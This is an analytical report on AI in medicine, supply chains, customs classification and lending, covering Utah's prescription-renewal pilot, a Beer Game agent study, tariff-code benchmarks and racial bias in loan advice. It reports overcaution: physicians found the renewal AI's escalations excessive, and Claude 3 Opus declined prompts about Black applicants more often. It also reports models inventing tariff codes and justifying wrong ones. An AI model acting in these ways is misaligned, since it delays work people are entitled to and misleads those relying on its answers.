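Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so either fewer than 250 patients had used the system or the state had continued full review for longer than the agreement required. The AI office had also started an independent review, which could correct for any leniency among Doctronic's physicians. In October 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still used the May figures and described the reduction in human oversight as a plan.

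### How much 250 patients can prove

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is the value of p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

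**upper 95% bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table's last column shows how many serious errors a service could make in 100,000 renewals if its error rate were at the bound.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
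| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but a small test can't distinguish a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one. A system that made a serious error once in every 1,000 cases would have a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, and a 29% chance of getting through 1,250.

Showing that the rate of serious errors is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviewed cases without one, 24 times the number of patients in the first two phases combined. In phase three, physicians would review that many only after the AI had handled between 300,000 and 600,000 renewals. A single serious error would raise the number of cases needed, because the upper bound on the rate after one error is about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases reviewed, or 1.9% for 250 cases.

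The calculation also depends on what counts as an error. If every renewal that neither physician found appropriate counted as one, the pilot's error rate would be about 3%, and the rule of three, which requires a run with no errors, would not apply. The rule is useful here only for serious errors, which the state would need to define before counting them.

### Where the pilot may break the assumptions

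The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If 250 renewals came from 100 patients, an error in one patient's history could affect several renewals, and the bound could then be close to 3%. The agreement avoids this problem by counting patients, as long as the state also counts patients when it judges the results.

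Errors can also cluster by drug. The AI might handle nearly everyone correctly but always miss one dangerous combination of medicines. If one patient in 500 takes that combination, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients takes it, in which case physicians would see no sign of the problem.

The system must also stay the same. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that physicians found many escalations overcautious, so the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose requests are straightforward, but it would make the AI more likely to approve a case it should escalate. Clean cases from before the change would be weak evidence of how the system performs after it. A stricter plan would restart the count after every substantial change, at least for the drugs affected.

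The test results apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that people who choose to use the pilot may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Early users might, for example, be better at describing their medical history. The list of drugs is also changing. The state has removed one, and Pavelle hopes to add injectables, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Experience with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the AI would handle injectables.

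Finally, the bound assumes that every error is noticed. If physicians notice only a share d of the errors, it rises to 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of cases. If they notice half, 250 apparently error-free cases are consistent with a true error rate of up to 2.4%, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 60,000 such cases. Physicians who approve the AI's recommendation nine times in ten may also check less closely over time, as people did in the experiments on complacency.

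An independent review would miss the same errors if the reviewers read only the AI's conversations with patients. They could find those errors by comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records and phoning those patients a few weeks later.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board wrote that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

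The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that their review had led to many changes. It also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board only advises the department, so it couldn't stop the pilot on its own.

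The state's argument is reasonable for phase one but doesn't cover phase three, when a physician would see at most a tenth of renewals. The state also assumes that reading the AI's summary is as good as assessing the patient. That is probably true for a stable patient on an allergy tablet, but a diuretic can disturb the body's salt levels, so a physician might want a recent blood test that neither the AI nor the reviewer has.

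In May the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Two members who had not signed the letter were present. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals are not a low-risk administrative task, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for physician oversight. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

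Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a critique published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. The critique pointed out that little evidence existed before the launch. The best-known figure, that Doctronic's AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of cases, came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals. The critique also objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results. The state has since started an independent evaluation and published some results.

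Another concern in the critique, that patients may see their doctors less, is harder to fix. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, where they may find unrelated problems. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by video, but a video call about one drug may not replace a full check-up.

### Access to health records

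Critics have also argued that the AI should see a patient's full electronic health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees that a record holds information that Surescripts lacks, such as laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. In its May memo it considered three options:

| Option | What it requires | Main drawback |
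|---|---|---|
| A | A retrieved record or a free telehealth appointment before the AI can renew | Excludes patients who have no accessible record and decline the appointment |
| B | Doctronic recommends either one, and records the reason if a patient declines | Patients can renew without either |
| C | Nothing new | Leaves the gap in information |

The office recommended option B. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and argued that a strict requirement could exclude the people the service might help most. It also noted that ordinary renewals often go ahead without a full record. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill from dispensing history alone, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met.

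The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks because an emergency refill covers a gap when the prescriber is unavailable, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision. The office concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that records matter most in long-term treatment.

Option B will make the pilot safer only if enough patients accept. If most decline, the state will have useful data on their reasons, but the AI will have little more information than before. The office's other proposals would do more to protect patients on the riskiest drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which may well be the one drug the state has since removed. Patients on three common blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory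 results on file. These requirements come close to option A for the blood thinners, but they would not exclude a patient who only needs an antihistamine.

### Missed medication and ordinary renewals

The main argument for the pilot is that patients are harmed when they stop taking their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. Patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment with a new doctor, and Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Renewing a prescription in minutes could keep some patients from running out of medicine.

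A renewal service can address only a small part of that harm. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Other patients forget their pills or stop because of side effects. The state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps, because it plans to measure most benefits in later phases. It has received anecdotal praise for the service's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages.

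Ordinary renewals are also imperfect. In many practices, a covering clinician approves a queue of requests with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. The AI asks every patient about side effects and interactions, which is more than some patients get now. If ordinary renewals have a serious error rate of one in 500, an AI with a rate of one in 1,000 would be an improvement, though still far short of one in 10,000. The AI office notes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so the standard Doctronic has to beat is unknown.

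A randomised trial could assign patients whose prescriptions are about to run out to either the AI service or their usual route, then compare how many miss medication and how many come to harm. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, it would need about 900 patients in each group to detect a fall in missed medication from 20% to 15%, and about 23,500 in each to detect a doubling of serious harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. A trial could therefore show that the service keeps people on their medicine long before it could show whether it seriously harms a few of them. These rates are invented, but the imbalance would remain with any realistic figures.

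## Agents that order stock and models that classify goods

Stock orders affect one another, unlike Utah's prescription renewals, which a physician can judge separately. If a firm orders too much this week, it needs less next week, and its supplier may mistake the large order for a rise in demand. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines how such mistakes spread when language models place every order in a simulated supply chain and nobody checks the orders.

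### How the Beer Game works

The simulation is the Beer Game, which business schools have used since the 1960s to teach supply-chain management. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to produce, and every other player decides how many to order from the next player up the chain. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy, while the rest see only the orders they receive.

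An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two weeks to arrive after the supplier ships it. Each case in storage costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case the player owes but can't deliver costs $1 a week. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost.

When customers start buying more, the retailer runs low and raises its order, but the extra beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A retailer who forgets about the beer already on its way orders extra again the next week, and the week after. The wholesaler sees orders rise far more than sales did, and it orders even more from the distributor. This is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from one firm to the next up the chain. When the beer arrives, everyone has too much and stops ordering.

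Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an agent. Each week, each agent receives a description of the costs and delays, its current stock and backlog, and its latest order and delivery. It returns the number of cases to order, and the simulation places the order.

### Agents against student teams

For comparison, the researchers used the results of 12 Georgia Tech groups, totaling more than 100 students, that had played under the same conditions. The table shows average costs for a 20-week game.

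| Who placed the orders | Average cost | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 35% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | 77% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit and shared sales data | $652 | 80% lower |

The best model, Qwen-3 4B, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The paper's detailed results list the same figures under an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced them.

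A few very bad games pull up the student average. Of the 11 teams in the average, five spent less than $1,100 and four spent more than $4,700, with a median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini therefore beat the average while doing worse than seven of the 11 teams. The 80% figure is more robust, because the best setup's average cost of $652 was lower than any student team's. The saving against the median team was 62%.

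The researchers left out a twelfth team, which had costs of $208,920. Including it would have raised the students' average cost to about $20,000 and made the agents look far better.

Agents also did better when a central program told all four of them what customers were buying, which cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of sales history and a volatility analysis helped the older GPT-4o mini a lot, but the newer models did worse than with current sales alone. Information about stock levels helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. By contrast, in a 2006 experiment described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found that sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect among human players, though it did not remove it. A firm therefore can't assume that data its planners find useful will also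 help an agent.

The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Asking GPT-4o mini to minimise the weighted average of storage and backlog costs, instead of total costs, cut the cost of its games by 44%. Among newer models, the new wording raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and lowered them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. These detailed results don't support the paper's claim that the effect on newer models is negligible.

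### Different orders in identical games

Each setup played the same game 30 times, with the same customer demand and instructions. In the 20-week games, the standard deviation of the total cost ranged from 13% of the average for GPT-4o mini, whose costs were consistently high, to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

The researchers used a 25-week game to study reliability, because small differences then have longer to build up.

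| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Most expensive of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

A firm that budgeted for GPT-5 mini's average cost would have needed more than twice that amount in the worst game, even though nothing about its customers had changed.

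Long and colleagues call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares a firm's orders in different weeks of one game. Agent bullwhip compares its orders in the same week of different games, and asks whether they vary more than those of the firm below it:

**amplification = variance of a firm's order across games ÷ variance of its customer's order across games**

A value above 1 means the games differ more from one another further up the supply chain. Here is an invented example for one week of four identical games.

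| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Wholesaler | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Distributor | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Factory | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 32 |

The variance quadruples at each step, so the amplification is 4. Every firm orders 8 cases on average, which is what customers buy, so a manager who looked only at averages would not see that the factory makes twice as much as needed in one game and nothing in another.

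In the real games with Qwen, the retailer's week 15 orders were almost the same in every game, while orders from the firms upstream varied widely. Each firm's orders also varied more between games as the weeks passed. An agent that ordered slightly too much in week 5 had more stock in week 8 than the same agent in another game, so it faced a different decision.

To find out how much of this came from the agents, the researchers split the variance into two parts:

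**total variance = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents' decisions**

Suppose a factory agent plays two games with low demand, ordering 6 cases in one and 10 in the other, and two games with high demand, ordering 10 and 22. Its average order is 8 when demand is low and 16 when demand is high, and the variance between those averages is 16. The variance of its orders around each average is 4 when demand is low and 36 when it is high, or 20 on average. The total variance is therefore 16 + 20 = 36. Better information about customers would mainly reduce the 16. The 20 would remain because the agent orders different amounts in the same situation.

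The researchers then removed the first part by having customers buy 4 cases every week. Orders still varied from game to game, and varied more at the factory than at the shop.

### How one extra case becomes several

A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why small errors grow. Each agent has a target for its stock, counting what it has on hand and on order and subtracting what it owes. It orders enough to reach the target, which it sets as follows:

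**target = θ × forecast + random error**

**forecast = λ × latest order received + (1 − λ) × previous forecast**

The multiplier θ is the number of weeks of demand the stock should cover, and λ sets how much the latest order changes the forecast. In this example, θ is 4, for three weeks of delay plus the week until the next order, and λ is 0.1.

If the retailer's target is one case too high for a single week, the retailer orders one extra case. The next week the target is back to normal, but the extra case is already on its way, so the retailer orders one too few. Each error therefore changes two orders, which is why the variance of the retailer's orders is twice the variance of its errors.

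The wholesaler must replace the extra case. It also raises its forecast by 0.1 and therefore its target by 0.4, so it orders 1.4 extra cases. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 extra, and the factory makes 2.74 extra. The retailer's cut the following week grows at each stage in the same way.

Variance depends on the squares of these numbers, so it should grow by about 1.4² = 1.96 at each step. The exact factor also includes the small corrections that each agent makes in later weeks:

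**Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ) ≈ 1.97**

Every agent also makes errors of its own. If these all have variance σ² and are independent, the variance at the k-th firm in the chain is at least:

**2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)**

The next table shows the result when the standard deviation of each agent's error is one case.

| Firm | Standard deviation of its orders, at least |
|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.4 cases |
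| Wholesaler | 2.4 cases |
| Distributor | 3.7 cases |
| Factory | 5.4 cases |

If customers buy 8 cases a week, each agent's own target is typically off by only one case, but the factory's production is typically off by more than four. A smoother forecast helps because a smaller λ brings Γ closer to 1, but even at Γ = 1 the four agents' errors would still add up.

These equations are best read as an explanation of why a chain of slightly inconsistent agents can be very inconsistent at the far end. Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow them. For example, the equations allow negative orders, while a real agent with too much beer can order no less than zero.

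### Why taking a vote did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the orders varied about as much from game to game as before. Using the median answer gave similar results.

The paper's explanation is that the model has no stable method for managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs or ignores the beer already on its way, and asking again repeats the same faulty reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders every time. The votes must have stayed close in some situations. If the model includes the beer on its way in half of its answers and orders 8 cases, but leaves it out of the other half and orders 20, a vote among 100 answers could go either way.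 The two games then have different amounts of stock, so the agents no longer face the same question.

The simplified model doesn't fully explain the result either. In that model, cutting the variance of every agent's errors by 90% would also cut the factory's variance by 90%. Voting probably failed because it barely reduced the errors, or because agents overreact to shortages in a way the equations leave out.

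### Spending limits and extra training

A spending limit worked much better than voting. Each agent got a fixed budget, and the simulation blocked any order the agent couldn't pay for. In the 20-week game, the limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. The reduction for Qwen was larger over 25 weeks, when extreme orders had more time to do damage.

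The other remedy was to train Qwen further on the game, using a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model plays a group of games, and the training compares their results. If four games cost $1,000, $1,200, $1,400 and $2,000, their average is $1,400 and their standard deviation is $374. Each game's score is the average cost minus its own cost, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training then makes the decisions from the first two games more likely and those from the last one less likely. In the version that worked best, the researchers scored each decision separately, by the agent's costs from that week onwards.

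The researchers trained the model on games with random demand averaging between 5 and 20 cases a week, then tested it on the standard pattern of 4 and 8. The table compares the two remedies for Qwen in the 25-week game.

| Version of Qwen | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Most expensive of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| With a spending limit | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
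| With extra training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Extra training saved more money than the spending limit, but the limit reduced the variation just as well without changing the model. Adding the limit to the trained model helped only slightly more. After training, no agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, which is a big improvement, though an order of 99 would still be twelve times what customers buy.

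When the researchers gave each firm a separate model and trained it only on that firm's own costs, the agents did worse than untrained ones. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs information on costs across the whole chain. But the successful version also scored decisions by each firm's own costs. Its clearest advantage was that a single model learned from all four positions, so pooling experience may matter more than knowing the total cost. Either would be difficult in practice, because real chains consist of separate companies that may not want to share a model or training data.

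Firms can't give closed models such as GPT-5 mini this kind of training, so for most a spending limit is the more practical safeguard. The researchers capped each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance because they had chosen it. Customers buy 184 cases over 25 weeks, so if a case counts as one unit of spending, an agent could order up to 368. A real firm has to guess future demand, so setting the limit is harder than in the experiment. If the firm guesses too low, the limit will block orders when sales rise.

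A budget for the whole period also allows one enormous order at the start, after which the agent can't order anything. A cap on each order would prevent that, but the possible damage would still depend on how often someone checks the stock. If a shop needs 100 units a week and caps each weekly order at 200, a faulty agent can build up 400 surplus units before a monthly stock count. A cap also doesn't help when an agent orders too little, which is the more dangerous mistake for a hospital pharmacy. A firm could handle both problems by having a person approve any order above a high threshold or below a low one. If such orders are rare, the buyer has time to review each one properly.

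### From the game to a real warehouse

Long and colleagues defend the use of students by citing earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students in the Beer Game. This only partly answers the objection, because students playing the game are usually new to it and have no tools, while firms commonly use software to calculate their orders. The study doesn't compare its agents with any such software.

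The usual calculation is simple. The firm sets a target, subtracts the stock it has and the stock on order, and orders the difference, often with a cap:

**order = the smaller of the cap and (target − stock on hand − stock on order), but never less than zero**

Suppose a firm has a target of 40 units, with 10 on hand and 14 on order. It needs 16 more, but if orders are capped at 12, it orders 12. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) notes that mathematicians have proved that, with the right target and cap, the cost of this kind of rule is at most 2.33 times the lowest possible. Nobody has such a guarantee for a language model that chooses a new number each week. The rule also always counts stock on order, and failing to do so is the mistake that starts most trouble in the Beer Game. It always gives the same order in the same situation.

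*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) combines an ordering rule with a language model. The rule calculates its target from past sales, with a cap to keep the flow of stock stable. In one version, the model receives the rule's recommendation and the assumptions behind it, such as steady demand and on-time deliveries, and may overrule the recommendation when those assumptions no longer hold.

*SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores for several such combinations on a test where customers who find an empty shelf go elsewhere. A planner who knew the future would score 0.87.

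| How the language model is used | Score |
|---|---|
| Chooses every order itself (three models) | 0.46 to 0.49 |
| Revises the rule's recommendation (best model) | 0.54 |
| Helps design the ordering method in advance, then places no orders | 0.63 |

The last row is the paper's own system, which its authors had an incentive to tune well, although they withheld the test cases from it. The models in the first two rows were also small and cheap. Regardless of these scores, using a model only at the design stage has an advantage if the finished method is an ordinary program. Such a program always places the same order in the same situation, so it adds none of the random errors behind agent bullwhip. A firm can also test it on years of past sales before letting it place orders.

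The Beer Game leaves out much of what makes real ordering difficult. It has one product, no price changes and no minimum order sizes, and demand changes only once. Textbooks and websites also describe its demand pattern and the best way to play it, and the agents' instructions mention it by name. Some models may have done well partly because their training data described the game. Testing the same agents on a disguised version with different numbers would show how much this helped.

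The inconsistency, however, probably does carry over to real firms. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and a real firm's situation is rarely that simple. Larger models might order more cheaply than the small ones in this study, but the Princeton tests give little reason to expect them to be more consistent.

### Tariff codes for imported goods

When an agent orders stock from abroad, each product also has to be classified under a customs code. The code determines the duty and sometimes whether the goods need a permit. The first six digits come from the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System, which more than 200 customs administrations use. Countries add their own digits after these, and US codes have ten in total.

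Choosing a tariff code is difficult because the rules often conflict until one knows which takes priority. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, give the example of plastic filament for 3D printers. One code covers the plastic it is made of, and another covers plastic in the form of thick thread. The tariff chapter's rules put form before material, so the second code is right. Language models typically get one aspect right, most often the material, and then write a fluent justification that ignores the priority rule. They may also make up codes.

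Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, built a test from published rulings by US Customs and Border Protection, the agency that decides disputed codes. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 18,000 rulings and tested it on 200 others. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, used 632 products from a large online marketplace and kept the sellers' messy descriptions. Zhang and colleagues later tested their own system on the same products.

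| Test | System | First six digits right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 US rulings | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| 200 US rulings | Llama 3.3 with extra training | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 632 marketplace products | GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| 632 marketplace products | Best agent, using GPT-5 and web search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| 632 marketplace products | Zhang and colleagues' system | 64.2% | Not tested |

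Yang and colleagues put the accuracy of experienced human experts at 95% for all ten digits. None of the systems came close.

With only 200 test cases, the true accuracy of the specially trained Llama could be anywhere from about 33% to 47%. Its lead over GPT-5 on the first six digits is four products and could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Flexify.AI, which sells tariff software. The rulings cover products that importers or brokers found hard enough to ask about, so everyday goods may be easier to classify. But the test may also be too easy, because a language model wrote the product descriptions after reading the full rulings, including the answers, and could have passed on hints that an ordinary seller would leave out.

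Adding the decision rules that human experts follow to the agents' instructions did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues tried this, the best agent's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, a second agent's improved slightly, and a third's stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for Chinese customs, gave the model less freedom. In their program, it must go through six stages in a fixed order, from identifying a product's material and purpose to comparing possible codes with the official notes. The program classified about 11 more products correctly than the best earlier agent, a gain of under two percentage points, but it also used a newer model. The fixed stages make mistakes easier to trace. For 102 of the 158 products where the first four digits were wrong, the right heading reached the last round of comparison, but the model ranked another one above it.

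The system may therefore be more useful for suggesting codes than for assigning them. Its first suggestion had the right four digits for 75% of products, and its top three included them for 91.5%. A customs broker could pick from three suggestions faster than from the whole tariff, but would need to remember that none of the three is right for about one product in twelve.

### Disagreement about the right code

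Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues reviewed all 226 products for which their system's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's. Another language model assessed each case first, and a trained human expert confirmed or overruled its assessment.

| Reviewer's conclusion | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules support the system's code better | 96 |
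| The benchmark's code is right | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the answer is faulty | 13 |

In one case, the benchmark listed a phone display under telephone parts, although the Harmonized System has had a separate heading for such displays since 2022. In another, the correct code for a video cable depended on the country.

The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8% for the system, counting the first and last rows as correct, but its counts give 515 of 632 products, or 81.5%. Even that is probably too high, because the reviewers, like the second physicians in Utah's pilot, looked only at disagreements. If the answer key is wrong as often as they believe, the system must also be wrong on some of the 406 products where it matched the key. The expert also saw a model's opinion first, which could have influenced the verdict. Yang and colleagues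 had found far fewer problems with the same answers, as only 2% differed when a senior expert rechecked a tenth of them.

The uncertainty is large enough to matter to an importer. In a catalogue of 10,000 similar products, the error rate under the original answer key would mean about 3,600 wrong six-digit codes, while the rate based on only the 34 clear mistakes would mean about 540. To know its own error rate, an importer needs its own experts to check a random sample, including products where the model seems obviously right.

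### A vendor's claim of 96.5%

Harmonize.ai, which sells classification software, reports a much better result on its web page *Evidence & Methodology*. It says that in January 2026 its product got all ten digits right for 193 (96.5%) of the 200 test cases from ATLAS.

The product searches a database of 73,962 US customs rulings before it answers. The test cases are also US customs rulings, and the company doesn't say whether it removed them from the database. If it didn't, the product could often have found the ruling that contained the answer. The product also applies 17 correction rules for recurring mistakes, and the company doesn't say whether it wrote them before or after seeing the test. When Yang and colleagues tested the product's language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, without any tools, it got all ten digits right for only 1.3% of items. The two tests differ, but nearly all of the product's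 accuracy must come from the database and the correction rules.

Looking up an existing ruling is a sensible way to classify a product that already has one, but it doesn't show how well the software would classify new products, which are what importers mostly need help with. A fair test would use only rulings issued after the company finalized its database and rules.

Evidence from logistics firms' daily operations is even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as production-grade and have revised it over several releases, but the accuracy they report comes from the benchmark. The Beer Game agents never bought real stock. The number of quotes or bookings that a freight company says its agents handle doesn't show how many mistakes reached customers.

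### Who pays for a wrong code

In the United States, the Tariff Act of 1930 requires the importer of record, usually the company bringing in the goods, to use "reasonable care" in classifying them. Hiring a broker or buying software doesn't remove that responsibility. If the tariff code is wrong, customs can claim the unpaid duty from the importer and can add a penalty even when the mistake was only negligent. The importer may recover some of the money from its vendor, depending on their contract. An importer that filed a model's codes without checking them would probably struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

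Zhang and colleagues list delayed shipments, civil penalties and later adjustments to the duty as possible results of a wrong code. A delay quickly shows that something is wrong, but often there is no delay, because customs administrations process more than a billion declarations a year and can't compare each one with the goods. A wrong code is usually a valid code for some other product, so it doesn't look like a mistake, and the goods arrive and sell as usual. The next stock count will reveal an order that is ten times too large but not a wrong customs code, because nothing in the warehouse depends on the code.

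The mistake may therefore be found only when an auditor compares old declarations with the products. Under US law, the government generally has five years to pursue a negligent violation. Suppose an importer brings in $50,000 of a product every week and pays 3% duty when the correct rate is 8%. It underpays by $2,500 a week. If an audit finds the mistake after two years, the importer owes $260,000 before any penalty. If the importer instead pays too much, customs has little reason to look for the mistake, and the importer may never find out.

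Consistency can make this kind of error worse. Agents in the Beer Game did damage by giving different answers to the same question, but a classification model that gives the same wrong code every week repeats the loss with each shipment. If its answers changed, someone might ask why. Importers can limit the damage by having an expert check the products with the most duty at stake before the first shipment. For a valuable product with two plausible codes, a US importer can also ask customs for a binding ruling, which settles the code before errors add up.

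## Loan decisions and financial analysis by language models

An audit may reveal a wrong customs code, but a lender's records never show which refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to test a model for mistaken refusals. It can submit an application twice, changing only one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the decision changes. It can also submit the same application twice unchanged to see whether the model repeats its decision.

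*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes financial institutions using LLMs to reconcile accounts, prepare regulatory reports and write to clients. In lending, a model can summarise an applicant's payslips and bank statements, draft the loan officer's memo for or against the loan, or recommend a decision. Even a summary can determine the decision if it omits the applicant's second job and the officer reads nothing else.

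Conventional credit scoring puts a fixed set of numbers, such as income and existing debt, through a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same score. An LLM responds to whatever text it receives, including details that a scoring formula has no field for, and it may give different answers to the same text.

Lenders have little reason to replace established credit-risk models with LLMs. LLMs are not normally used on their own to model credit risk, and they usually predict less accurately than those models when working from tables of numbers, according to *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). LLMs are better suited to reading documents, and several studies have proposed combining them with conventional models.

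### Changing the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested whether a model's lending advice depends on race. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They kept the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state the same.

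In April 2024, the researchers sent all 6,000 versions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each in a separate conversation and with the temperature set to zero. The model had to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. In further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a typically Black or white name, or with the city in each state that had the largest or smallest share of Black residents.

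| Signal of race | Approval rate for Black applicants, compared with white | Interest rate for Black applicants, compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No clear difference | 0.06 points higher |

Describing an applicant as Black reduced the chance of approval as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. The gaps were larger for riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved than a white applicant and faced an interest rate 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $99 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

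The results for names and cities are closer to what could happen at a real lender. US lenders collect data on race but are not allowed to use it in the decision, so a model's input would rarely state it. The input could easily include a name and an address, for example when the model answers a customer's question. Names and cities may also suggest things other than race, such as wealth, but every application already listed the applicant's income, debts and credit score.

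Bowen and colleagues then gave the applications with stated race to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, although two showed no clear gap in approvals and one approved everybody. The models also differed greatly in strictness. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% of applications, while Meta's two Llama 3 models approved 99% to 100%. A lender that switched models could therefore have changed the outcome for far more applicants than the race gap affected.

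Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. When it declined, it sometimes objected that race should not be a factor in lending. In a working system, a safeguard like this would have delayed Black applicants' files more often than white applicants' files.

### Asking the model to avoid bias

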